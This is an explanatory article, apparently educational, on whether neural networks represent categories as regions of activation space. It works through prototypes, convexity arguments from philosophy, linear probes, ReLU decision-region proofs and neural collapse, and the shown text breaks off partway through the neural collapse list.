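# Whether neural networks represent categories as regions of a high-dimensional space

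## What it means to represent a category as a region

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. At every stage, the program holds a list of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. Several hundred specify a point in a space that nobody can draw, though the same rules of distance and angle apply there. On one widely held view, a category like "dog" is a region of that space, and the network labels new photographs of dogs correctly because their points fall in the same region as the points for earlier photographs of dogs.

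A similar, older idea is Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which treats human concepts as regions in a space of similarities. For neural networks, the idea remains a conjecture. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes the whole study of such geometry as a set of broad hypotheses with "suggestive yet partial evidence". Part of the difficulty is that different studies use the same terms for different things, so it helps to begin with a network small enough to draw.

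### A network with two coordinates

Take a grey picture 16 pixels wide and 16 pixels high. Each pixel has a brightness, so the picture amounts to 256 numbers. A *unit*, the smallest working part of a network, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The number that comes out is the unit's *activation*. A *layer* is a set of units that all receive the same incoming numbers. If a layer has two units, every picture leaves it as a pair of numbers, and one can mark the pair as a dot on graph paper. The sheet of graph paper is then the *activation space* of that layer: the space in which each input is a point whose coordinates are the outputs of the layer's units. (Some people call it "hyperspace". *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks*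 (2019) uses "activation space" more narrowly, for the dots alone without the empty paper around them.)

The weights determine where the dots fall. *Categorization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, shows this with pictures of faces at this size. Two random sets of weights turn the 256 numbers into a plot with little useful order. Weights trained to tell emotions and genders apart produce a much tidier plot of the same faces, with emotion along one axis and gender along the other.

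*Training* is the search for such weights. In the simplest case, each example comes with a *label*, the name of its category. The program computes how far the network's outputs are from the labels, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Other kinds of training need no labels from people. For example, a language model can learn by filling in words that the program has hidden.

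Practical networks rarely narrow to two units, but in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) cut the last layer before the outputs of a handwritten-digit recognition network down to two units and plotted each image as a point. The points fell into ten groups, which the network's final layer could separate with straight boundaries. The groups were spread out, however, so two examples of the same digit could lie far apart.

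The groups may not have been round either, judging by a similar plot in *Decoupled Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018). In that plot, a dot's angle around the origin depended on its class, while its distance from the origin varied within the class and grew with the confidence of the prediction. Such groups look like the spokes of a wheel, and a dot near the hub can lie closer to a neighbouring spoke than to the far end of its own. Calling categories "clusters" can therefore mislead, because the word suggests round blobs.

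Most networks of interest have far more coordinates. *On convex conceptual regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) examines image, speech and text models that have 768 coordinates in each layer studied.

### Three prototypes and a new point

Suppose a network trained on dogs, cats and birds represents each example with two coordinates. The average position, or *centroid*, is (1, 1) for dogs, (5, 1) for cats and (3, 5) for birds. A close counterpart in psychology is the prototype, a statistical centre of past instances. In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2024) explains that, according to prototype theory, people put a thing in the category whose prototype it most resembles. If closeness between points stands for resemblance, the rule becomes "take the label of the nearest prototype".

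The rule applies to every point on the sheet, including those where no picture has landed. The points equally far from dog and cat form the vertical line x = 3. The border between dog and bird lies on the line x + 2y = 8, and the border between cat and bird lies on the line 2y − x = 2. The three lines meet at (3, 2.5), which is 2.5 away from each prototype. The borders run outwards from there and divide the sheet into three wedge-shaped cells.

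A new picture arrives and lands at (3.5, 2). Its distances are:

| Prototype | Position | Distance from (3.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 1) | √(2.5² + 1²) ≈ 2.69 |
| Cat | (5, 1) | √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.80 |
| Bird | (3, 5) | √(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.04 |

The rule gives the label "cat", even if no earlier picture landed on or very near that point. Regions could explain generalisation in this sense, because a few examples fix the prototypes, and the prototypes determine the label of every other point.

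The prototypes also determine the category of absurd points. A meaningless pattern of static might have the coordinates (−400, −900). Its nearest prototype is the dog, about 986 away, while the cat is 988 away and the bird 991. The static therefore counts as a dog, though the margin is tiny compared with its distance from any dog.

Each of the three cells is *convex*, which means that a straight line between any two points in a cell stays inside that cell.

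### Input space and activation space

The 256 brightness values of the original picture are also coordinates. They define the *input space*, in which every possible picture is a point before the network processes it. Distance in input space is a poor guide to resemblance. For example, a black 16-by-16 picture might contain a full-height white vertical line one pixel wide, with white as 1 and black as 0. Moving the line one pixel to the right changes 32 pixels, so the new picture is √32, or about 5.7, from the old one. Erasing the line changes only 16 pixels, a distance of 4. The picture of the line is therefore closer to a blank picture than to one with the same line one pixel over. Much of the appeal of the region view rests on the hope that a trained network maps pictures into a space where nearby points do belong together.

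Results about a network's input space need not hold in the space of its units' outputs, or vice versa. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, give a tiny network that shows why. It takes a single number x and has two units, which output −x³ and x³, so every input maps to a point on one diagonal line through the origin. A horseshoe-shaped region of the plane can cover this line near (−8, 8) and (8, −8) with its two ends, while its bend passes well away from the origin. The region is connected, but the inputs that map into it form two separate pieces, one around 2 and one around −2, because the numbers between those pieces map to the gap between the horseshoe's ends.

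A region can be connected in activation space but disconnected in input space. Ordinary networks are continuous, so they map an unbroken path of inputs to an unbroken path of activations. But a straight path may become bent, so a convex region of inputs may not stay convex. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) takes two inputs with the same label and searches input space for a path between them along which the label never changes. The search begins with the straight line between the two and bends it wherever it leaves the region. A successful search is evidence that the label's inputs form a connected region, but it doesn't show what shape the category has in any later layer.

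### Decision regions and concept regions

The word "region" is also ambiguous, and this causes more trouble than the choice of space. Suppose the picture at (3.5, 2), which the rule labelled "cat", is actually a photograph of a dog. Does the point belong to the cat region or the dog region?

The *decision region* of a category is the set of points to which the network assigns that label, whether or not the label is right. The *concept region* is the part of activation space that true examples of the category occupy. A dog that the network mislabels as a cat lies in the decision region for "cat" and the concept region for "dog". *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) uses the second sense, describing a concept at a given layer as the set of activations that inputs containing the concept produce there.

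Decision regions and concept regions differ even when a classifier never makes a mistake. Decision regions fill the entire space, including inputs that are only static, and cannot overlap, whereas concept regions may occupy a small part of the space and can overlap. For example, a scrawled digit can look as much like a 4 as a 9, and *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025), a mathematical treatment of ambiguous inputs, assumes such overlap. Categories of different kinds also overlap because one thing can belong to several of them at once. The chapter by Computational Cognitive Neuroscience notes that one face can be female, old and happy.

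The dog cell can also differ in shape from the set of dogs inside it. The dogs in the example might form a ring or two separate clumps, and the cell around them would still be convex. A short proof establishes that the decision regions in the last layer of an ordinary classifier are always convex. This follows from how the last layer divides the space, so it isn't evidence about how the network arranges dogs.

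Published work mixes the two meanings. Tětková and colleagues define a conceptual region as a set of annotated points, which makes it a concept region, but one of their reasons for expecting such regions to be convex is that a standard final layer produces convex decision regions. *Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us* (Jensen, 2025), a news article from the same university about later research there, refers to the "convexity of conceptual regions", which could mean either kind of region.

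### Three claims

The claim that a network represents categories as regions can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The *partition claim* is that activation space divides into regions, one or more for each category. This is true of a classifier by construction. A classifier has one output number for each class and, as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes, assigns the label of the class with the largest output. The dog region is the set of points for which the "dog" output is largest. Except for exact ties, every point belongs to the region of some class. This is also true of a network with random weights and worthless labels, so no experiment on a classifier could provide evidence against the claim.

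The partition claim has slightly more content when applied to concept regions, since it would fail if dogs and cats landed on the same points. But it is still very easy to satisfy. As long as no dog coincides exactly with a cat, one can draw a tiny bubble around each dog and call all the bubbles together "the dog region". Such a region would be useless for generalisation, because the next dog would almost certainly fall outside every bubble. Otsuka makes the corresponding point about concepts with the philosophers' example of "grue", a made-up category that contains green things observed before a certain date and blue things observed after it. Gerrymandered patches do not make a genuine concept, so a theory of concepts as regions has to restrict the shapes it allows.

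The *shape claim* adds that the regions are connected, compact and close to convex. Evidence against it would include examples of one category sitting in many scattered patches, or a straight line between two dogs that passes through many cats. Compactness fails if dogs often lie farther from one another than from the nearest cats. Wen and colleagues found that digits formed loose groups in a network trained only to give the right labels, so such training does not guarantee compactness. They then added a training term that pulls each example towards the centre of its class, and accuracy rose from 97.37% to 99.28% on a test of whether two photographs show the same person, using people absent from the training data. This supports compact regions as a design goal, but it is weaker evidence about networks that were not trained to form them.

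The *use claim* is that the network's later computation, and therefore its generalisation, depends on which region a point lies in. This is true by definition for decision regions at the last layer, because each region is the set of points that receive a given label. The claim needs testing for concept regions and for earlier layers. The direct test is to move an activation from the dog region to the cat region, change nothing else and check the output. If the output remains "dog", the claim fails for that layer. The claim would also be weakened if the network regularly labelled new dogs correctly even though their activations lay far from those of all the dogs seen in training.

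Much of the published evidence comes from a simpler method, the *linear probe*, which is a linear classifier trained to read off a category from a network's activations. In the two-coordinate example, a probe for dogs against cats is a straight line across the sheet, with dogs on one side. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they measure each layer without influencing the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with fifty layers, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the deepest block measured, and it fell at almost every step between. Training rewards easy separation only at the final layer, so the steady improvement in earlier layers is a by-product.

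The same paper reports that in a small network for handwritten digits, the random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. A successful probe therefore does not necessarily mean that training created a region. It also reveals little about the region's shape, since the activations for dogs could form a ring or a tight cluster and still lie on one side of a line. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, notes that a probe uses only a few directions of activation space, and that the activations can form any shape in the other directions without changing the probe's accuracy. A probe also does not show whether the network uses the information it detects, because the researcher added the probe from outside. The robot study therefore follows its measurements with interventions to test whether the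 model relies on the measured geometry.

The main rival description is the linear representation hypothesis, which identifies a concept with a direction in activation space. In the version given by *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a point farther along the direction has more of the property. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept, so several concepts can be present at once.

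## The philosophical case for similarity spaces and the objections

Psychologists and philosophers argued over whether categories are regions of a similarity space long before anyone could inspect a large neural network. The arguments in favor give reasons to expect such regions, and most of the objections apply to modern networks with little change.

### Why a category has to cover an area

An animal never meets exactly the same situation twice, so what it learns from one event is useful only if it carries over to slightly different events. According to the encyclopedia article *Universal law of generalization*, the psychologist Roger Shepard gave this as his reason for studying generalisation. His example was a bird that has eaten one earthworm and then finds another that looks slightly different. The bird must treat the first worm as a sample of some larger set of edible things. If possible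 things are points in a space, a set that includes slightly different worms covers a region of that space.

*Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (Shepard, 1987) made the idea measurable. Experimenters teach a response to one stimulus and count how often it carries over to others. They then arrange the stimuli in a space so that the chance of a response depends only on the distance between stimuli. That chance falls roughly exponentially with distance. Distance must predict generalisation here, because the experimenters chose the distances to make it do so. The finding is that one simple curve fits so many cases. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2024) reports that it also fits naturalistic stimuli.

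Shepard derived the curve from regions, in an argument that he and Kannappan restate in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (1990). The learner assumes that the first stimulus lies in a "consequential" region of unknown location, size and shape. Suppose that worms differ only in length, so the region is an interval, and that intervals 2, 4 and 8 units long are equally likely. An interval of length s that contains the first worm also contains a worm at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. The average over the three lengths is 0.71 at distance 1, 0.42 at distance 2, 0.17 at distance 4 and 0.08 at distance 6. If the probability of length s is instead proportional to s·e^(−s/m), for some constant m, the average is exactly e^(−d/m), an exponential curve.

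Every interval in this calculation has a sharp edge, but the bird's response fades smoothly because the bird doesn't know where the edge is. A network's confidence could therefore decline gradually even if its regions have sharp boundaries. Shepard and Kannappan add that, as examples accumulate, the curve should move towards the actual probability of the consequence at each point.

The premise that no situation recurs gives a reason to think that categories are extended, but the simple shape of the intervals is an extra assumption. Two separate intervals or a ring would also have room for new worms.

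### From behaviour to activation space

Shepard inferred his space from behaviour, so it need not match anything inside the animal. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that it does. According to Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), he held that closeness in a neural network's activation space captures similarity of meaning. Fodor and Lepore's *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) discusses at length one of his examples, a space of faces. Its axes stand for properties that affect how alike two faces look, such as nose width, and each face has its own region. Churchland drew three axes but thought the human space for faces had at least twenty.

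Laakso and Cottrell list several facts that the proposal would explain. People largely agree about which things are alike, recognise a word faster after a related word, and treat typical members of a category differently from atypical ones. The proposal also fits NETtalk, a neural network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text. Its middle layer grouped the hard "c" with "k" and, at the coarsest level, separated vowels from consonants.

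Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, refined the proposal so that clusters of activations, rather than single activations, carry meaning. On this view, a network can acquire a new representation when a new cluster forms during training.

Fodor and Lepore thought the geometry was less of an advance than it looked, because a traditional list of yes-or-no features is also a space, with axes that take only two values. In their view, calling a concept a region amounts to claiming that a natural choice of axes exists, and it is hard to explain where those axes come from.

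### Gärdenfors and the demand for convexity

Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces makes a stronger claim, that a concept is natural only if its region is convex. *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World* (Scholz, 2025) explains his standard example, colour. Every possible colour is a point with a hue, a saturation and a brightness, and the concept "green" is a region of those points. If that region is convex, any colour between two greens is also green.

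One reason to require that concepts be convex regions is that this would make them easier to learn. A child who hears "yellow" applied to a banana could guess that the word means all yellow things, only this banana, or this banana and that blue car. Clatterbuck and Gentry point out in *Learning incommensurate concepts* that a learner who considers only convex regions can infer from two yellow things that everything between them in the space is yellow. They allow that a different restriction might be the right one.

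Convexity alone would be of little use to a learner in a large network. In a layer with 768 coordinates, up to 768 examples span a flat sheet with no volume, so a new photograph would almost never land exactly on it. The inference works only if dogs vary in far fewer directions than the layer has coordinates, or if the learner also relies on closeness, as the nearest-prototype rule does.

Another argument for convex regions is that they help speakers agree. Scholz describes conversation in Gärdenfors's account as a "meeting of minds", in which people with different concepts adjust to each other until they reach a fixed point, a meaning that the exchange no longer changes. Brouwer's theorem in topology guarantees such a point if each round of adjustment is a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself. A ring has no such guarantee, because a quarter turn maps the ring to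 itself but moves every point. The theorem also holds for a banana-shaped region, which is not convex, because one can deform it into a ball without tearing it. The need for agreement is therefore a reason to expect regions without holes, but not a reason to expect them to be convex.

According to Scholz, Gärdenfors also thinks convex regions result from a compromise, because a mind with limited memory needs categories that are informative but few. Human languages provide some evidence for this compromise. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes a study in which the colour vocabularies of different languages closely matched the divisions that best trade accuracy against compression. Räz thinks the comparison extends to neural networks only if training drives them towards the same trade-off, and researchers dispute whether it does.

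The philosopher José Hernández-Conde argued against the convexity requirement in *A Case against Convexity in Conceptual Spaces* (2017). One of his objections is that nearest-prototype regions are convex only under certain ways of measuring distance. Depending on how the dimensions relate, Shepard's law uses either ordinary straight-line distance or "city-block" distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical gaps. If the dog prototype is at (0, 0) and the cat prototype is at (4, 2), the points (0.5, 4) and (2.5, 0) are both closer to the dog prototype under city-block distance. But the point halfway between them, (1.5, 2), is 3.5 from the dog prototype and only 2.5 from the cat prototype, so the dog region is not convex.

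Hernández-Conde also objected that people may weight concepts unequally. Suppose that a broad category has its prototype at 0 on a line and a narrow one has its prototype at 3, and that a thing belongs to the narrow category only if it is at least twice as close to the narrow prototype as to the broad one. The narrow category then runs from 2 to 6, and the broad category covers the points on both sides of it.

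Both objections concern what follows from the theory. Whether a trained network's representations of dogs form a nearly convex region has to be measured, and Tětková and colleagues have tried to do so.

### Two networks with different axes

Fodor and Lepore's main objection to Churchland was that his theory gives no way to compare the concepts of two minds. The position of a point means something only relative to what the axes measure. If one axis of the face space measured the weight of a face's owner instead of the width of the nose, closeness would no longer predict which faces look alike. Two people rarely have the same axes. Someone who knows how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara has a coordinate for Nebraska that someone who has never heard of Guadalajara lacks. If one person's point for Nebraska has four coordinates and the other's has three, there is no defined distance between them.

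The problem is worse for artificial networks because two networks can have different numbers of units. Even when the numbers match, unit 17 in one doesn't correspond to unit 17 in the other. If a concept is a position along particular axes, then no two networks share a concept of "dog".

Laakso and Cottrell replied that the axes don't matter, because a point gets its meaning from its distance to other points. In the earlier example, the prototypes were the dog at (1, 1), the cat at (5, 1) and the bird at (3, 5). Another network might have three units and place the dog at (0, 0, 2), the cat at (0, 4, 2) and the bird at (4, 2, 2). In both networks the dog is 4 from the cat, and the bird is about 4.47 from each, so the animals are arranged identically even though the networks share no axes.

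To test the reply, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in different formats, which stood in for the sense organs of different species. A "real" format gave the intensity of light at several wavelengths as decimals, a "binary" format wrote the same intensities in zeros and ones, and a "Gaussian" format spread each intensity over five inputs. A "sequential" format gave only the sample's number in the catalogue, which carried some information because the catalogue was ordered by colour. They then computed the distance between every pair of samples in each network's hidden layer, the layer between input and output, and correlated the distances from different networks. A correlation of 1 means that the distances rise and fall together perfectly.

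| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same format, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian formats | above 0.8 |
| Same format, between 3 and 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Real and sequential formats, in the second experiment | about 0.3 |

The number of units made almost no difference, which answers a large part of the objection. The evidence about different "species" is weaker, because the real, binary and Gaussian inputs already correlated with one another at about 0.6 or more before any training, so the networks started from similar information. The sequential format was a harder test, and its agreement with the others was somewhat lower in the first experiment and about 0.3 in the second, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

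The method also requires knowing which point belongs to which sample. In the example above, swapping the dog and the cat changes none of the distances, so distances alone cannot determine which point stands for dogs. Laakso and Cottrell solve this by labelling each point with the input that caused it. But Fodor and Lepore had already asked why causal links to the world cannot fix the meaning of "dog" directly if they can fix the meaning of an axis such as redness. If they can, the geometry would describe how concepts relate to one another without explaining what they are about.

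Fodor and Lepore themselves responded that Churchland had confused a space whose axes stand for properties, such as softness, with one whose axes stand for neurons. A match between two arrangements of neural activity does not establish a match in meaning, or even in function. They imagine a small brain in which a certain pattern of activity makes the animal flee. In a larger brain containing the same neurons, with the same connections among themselves, that pattern might cause nothing. For an artificial network, this means that the layout of one layer cannot settle the use claim, which depends on what later layers do.

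Neuroscientists face the same matching problem when they compare brain recordings with models, and Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced a similar method for it in *Representational Similarity Analysis*. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that the method can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. For instance, if every dog in a set of photographs stands on grass and every fish swims in water, a network that sorts by background and one that sorts by animal could produce similar distances between the photographs. Agreement between networks also doesn't show that the categories form simple regions, since two networks could scatter dogs across the same separate patches.

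### Combining concepts

People combine concepts freely, and a theory of concepts as regions should explain how. It can explain some uses of "and", such as "red and square", as the overlap of two regions. If both regions are convex, the overlap is too, because the line between any two points in the overlap lies in both regions.

"Pet fish" is the usual counterexample. A goldfish is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. If the typical pet, perhaps a cat, is at (0, 0) and the typical fish, perhaps a trout, is at (10, 0), then categories that extend 4 units from their prototypes don't overlap, so nothing counts as a pet fish. Categories that extend 7 units do overlap, and the overlap can include a goldfish at (5, 4), but the point closest to both prototypes is (5, 0), halfway between a cat and a trout. So although the overlap may contain the right animals, the prototypes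 of "pet" and "fish" don't determine the prototype of "pet fish". Clatterbuck and Gentry note that Fodor denied, for this kind of reason, that prototypes are genuine concepts.

Applying "or" or "not" to convex categories can produce a category that is not convex. On the sheet with dogs, cats and birds, (2, −2) is in the dog cell and (8, 6) is in the bird cell, but the point halfway between them, (5, 2), is in the cat cell. The category "dog or bird" is therefore not convex, and neither is "not a cat", which covers the same points.

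A defender of convexity can answer that these are not natural categories. Otsuka recounts an old complaint that if any two things can form a concept, then cherries and raw meat give us "red juicy food", which seems useless. But in the traditional hierarchy that Otsuka describes, "mammal" is also a disjunction of humans, tigers and so on. The defender needs convexity to rule out "red juicy food" but allow "mammal", which works only if the space already places mammals together. Clatterbuck and Gentry argue that perceptual similarity won't group the members of abstract concepts in this way, and that learning must change the space itself.

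Fodor and Lepore object more generally that similarity of meaning is not enough to explain how concepts combine. They argue that "brown" has to contribute the same meaning to "brown dog" and "brown cat", or nobody could understand new phrases from familiar words. Shea accepts a limit of this kind and does not claim that networks can combine meaningful clusters in all the ways that thought requires. A language model has to handle combinations such as "pet fish" and "not a cat", while a classifier with a fixed list of labels does not.

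### Does a region that tracks dogs represent dogs?

A region that contains all the dogs in a large test set and nothing else does not necessarily represent dogs, because it would also track anything that always accompanies dogs. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, a defence of the use of meaning in brain science, discusses Egan's version of this problem. A brain response that occurs with faces also occurs with face-like shapes, such as two dots above a curved line. In Egan's view, researchers call it a response to faces because that is the most intuitive description.

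Räz makes a similar point about image classifiers. A network that learns to recognise hangars and airfields may develop a unit that seems to detect aeroplanes. But the unit may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and researchers can't tell which from ordinary photographs. Räz suggests combining several methods and using artificial images, which allow researchers to vary one property at a time.

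Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for representation. The relevant part of the network must become active when the concept is present, and removing or altering that part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. A linear probe tests only the first condition. López-Rubio (2020), in *Throwing light on black boxes*, describes networks that appear to meet both. When researchers activated the units associated with an object in an image-generating network, the object appeared in the picture, along with suitable changes around it, though a door often failed to appear in the middle of the sky. Freiesleben doubts that single units generally qualify, because many respond only weakly to their supposed concept and do not play its role. A region of a whole layer avoids this objection, but it must still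 meet both conditions.

The two conditions do not fully solve Egan's problem. Freiesleben mentions a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. On ordinary photographs, its "wolf" region would meet both conditions, because photographs of wolves would fall in it and disrupting it would spoil the predictions. Only photographs of wolves without snow, or of snow without wolves, would reveal the mistake. Interventions can establish that a network uses a region, but unfamiliar examples are needed to find out what the region tracks.

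Some philosophers think that having a concept takes more than having a region in a similarity space. Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that a concept has to combine with others. Alex, a parrot trained to answer questions about objects, could say whether two unfamiliar things differed in colour or in shape. Boge draws on an account in which having the concept of one colour requires a contrasting colour and at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as shapes, that can combine with either colour. Boge thinks that networks have "functional concept proxies", internal structures that serve some of the functions of concepts but fail in revealing ways. Networks could still represent categories as regions on this view, but a well-placed region for "dog" would not by itself be a concept in the fuller sense.

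### What the arguments predict

The arguments lead to predictions that researchers can test on trained networks:

- If Shepard's account carries over to activation space, a network should extend a label less reliably to new inputs whose activations lie farther from those of the training examples.
- If natural categories are convex, points on the line between two dog activations should also belong to dogs. If compactness is what makes learning easy, tighter categories should need fewer examples.
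- If distances carry meaning, separately trained networks should place the same inputs at similar relative distances, even when the inputs arrive in different formats.
- If categories depend on resemblance, those that depend on a rule or a relation, or on "or" and "not", should be harder to learn or should occupy several regions.
- If concepts combine as Fodor and Lepore require, "brown" should make the same contribution to an activation whether the brown thing is a dog or a cat.
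- If a network uses its regions, moving an activation between them should change the output.
- If a region represents wolves, it should include wolves photographed on grass and exclude snow with no wolf in it.

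## What mathematics guarantees about category regions

Some facts about category regions follow from a network's arithmetic and can be proved without experiments. Most of the proofs concern decision regions, the sets of points that receive a given label. They establish much less about concept regions, where the activations for actual examples of a category, such as dogs, lie.

### Why decision regions in the last layer are convex

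A classifier's final layer computes one score for each category. The score for "dog" is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations that enter the layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, the *bias*. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. This preserves the order of the scores, so the category with the highest score also has the highest probability.

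Suppose "dog" has the highest score at two points, p and q. Every point on the straight line between them has the form (1 − t)p + tq, with t between 0 and 1. Since each score is a weighted sum plus a constant, the dog score at that point is (1 − t) times the dog score at p plus t times the dog score at q, and every other category's score mixes in the same proportions. For example, if the dog and cat scores are 5 and 4 at p, and 3 and 1 at q, they are 4 and 2.5 halfway between. A mixture of larger numbers always exceeds the same mixture of smaller ones, so "dog" has the highest score all along the line, and its decision region is therefore convex.

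The proof does not depend on the values of the weights, so it also covers untrained networks. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) prove the same result in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. Convex decision regions in the last layer therefore do not indicate that a network has learned natural concepts in Gärdenfors's sense.

The guarantee also covers any earlier stage separated from the final layer only by rotating, stretching or shifting the space, because these steps keep convex regions convex. It usually extends back only as far as the nearest *ReLU*, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use softmax in their middle layers to set how much weight each part of the input receives. The proof doesn't apply to this softmax, because it is used to average vectors rather than to choose between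 categories, though Tětková and colleagues count it as another reason to expect convexity.

### Linear pieces and a category in two parts

For any input, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, with an output of zero. As long as no unit switches, the network is a chain of weighted sums, so each score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a flat-sided region called a *polytope*. The proof above applies inside each polytope, so the part labeled "dog" is convex. The full decision region for "dog" in input space is a union of these parts, which need not touch.

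A network with one input, x, is enough to show this. Let the category be all numbers with |x| > 1.5, and let the hidden layer have two units, h1 = ReLU(x − 1) and h2 = ReLU(−x − 1).

| Input x | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | In the category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

On the input line, the category has two separate pieces, one below −1.5 and one above 1.5. In the activations, the rule becomes h1 + h2 > 0.5, so both pieces fall in one convex decision region, the area on one side of a straight line.

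The decision region is now in one piece, but the concept region is still in two. Category members above 1.5 lie on the h1 axis, and those below −1.5 lie on the h2 axis. The point halfway between the activations for 2 and −2, (0.5, 0.5), is inside the decision region, but no input lands there because the two units are never active at the same time. A further unit that adds h1 and h2 would join the two pieces, since it would send both 2 and −2 to 1.

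Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2023), in *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks*, work through a similar case in two dimensions. Their network takes two numbers, each −1 or 1, and has to tell whether they differ. Its output is 2·ReLU(x + y + 1) − 4·ReLU(x + y) − 1, and a positive output means "different". Two units could have four on-off patterns, but the second unit can't be on while the first is off, so the plane divides into only three parallel bands. The output is positive where x + y lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the region for "different" is a strip with a "same" half-plane on each side.

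Large networks have far more polytopes. The maximum number grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Sattelberg and colleagues observe that complex networks with high-dimensional inputs typically have more polytopes than training examples. Some polytopes contain no data. A category such as "dog" would therefore normally cover a great many polytopes.

The number of polytopes does not measure how complicated a category's shape is either. In *Tessellation-Filtering ReLU Neural Networks*, Moser, Lewandowski and colleagues give the example of checking whether every number in a list is positive. The region is convex, with one flat side for each number, yet a ReLU network that computes it can cut the space into exponentially many polytopes. They propose counting "notches" instead, the convex pieces needed to account for a region's departures from convexity. This count is the same for every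 network with the same boundary. Counting separate pieces and holes is too coarse, because a region in one piece with no holes can still have a very jagged edge. The paper also cites a result that the total number of pieces and holes can grow exponentially with the number of units in a deep network, but only polynomially in a shallow one.

### When a region has to stay in one piece

Nguyen and colleagues proved that some networks cannot produce a disconnected decision region at all. Every decision region in input space is connected if the network meets these conditions:

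- No hidden layer has more units than the input has numbers, and no hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank. In such a narrowing network, this means that no unit's weights are a combination of the weights of other units in its layer.
- The activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and its outputs cover all the real numbers. "Leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, qualifies.

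The proof works backwards from the last hidden layer, where the decision region is convex and therefore connected. Undoing the activation function can bend the region but keeps it connected. Undoing the weighted sums replaces each point with all the points that the layer maps to it. These points form parallel flat sets, so the resulting region is also connected. Repeating the two steps for each earlier layer shows that the region is connected in the input space. It may have bent along the way, so the theorem does not guarantee that it is convex there.

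The same reasoning applies to any hidden layer if one treats its activations as the input. If the remaining layers meet the conditions, the decision regions in that layer's activation space are also connected.

The line example falls outside the theorem because it has two hidden units for one input number and uses ordinary ReLUs. Either difference alone can allow a category to have separate pieces. Nguyen and colleagues construct a ReLU network with two inputs and two units in every layer in which (0, 0) and (0, 5) belong to separate pieces of the same category. In networks with leaky ReLUs, two inputs and one hidden layer, they found that two hidden units produced a roughly straight boundary, while three could produce separate pieces. Many practical networks also fall outside the theorem. ResNet-50, for example, uses ordinary ReLUs, and its first layer turns a picture of 150,528 numbers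 into 802,816 activations.

A connected region is a disadvantage when the true category has two parts. Nguyen and colleagues showed this by rotating a picture of the digit 1. One category contained versions within 5° of upright, and the other contained versions tilted by 15° to 20° to either side. The pictures had 784 pixels and the hidden layer had 784 units, so the region for "tilted" had to be connected. The trained network made no errors on its training pictures. But the researchers found a path from a left-tilted to a right-tilted digit along which the network labeled every picture they sampled "tilted" with high confidence, including pictures that looked upright. The path ran through an *adversarial example*, a picture with a small change that makes the network give the wrong label.

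### Neural collapse

The proofs so far allow the dogs to lie anywhere within their region. A separate body of work concerns where training puts them.

Training often continues after a network labels every training example correctly. The *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, is still above zero at that point because the network gives each correct label a probability below 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured the activations entering the final layer during this phase. They found four tendencies, which together they named *neural collapse*:

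- **Shrinking spread:** the activations of each category's training examples converge on their centroid.
- **Symmetry:** after one subtracts the average of all the activations, the centroids have equal lengths and every pair is at the same angle, the largest that allows this. Three centroids form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The general name is a *simplex equiangular tight frame*.
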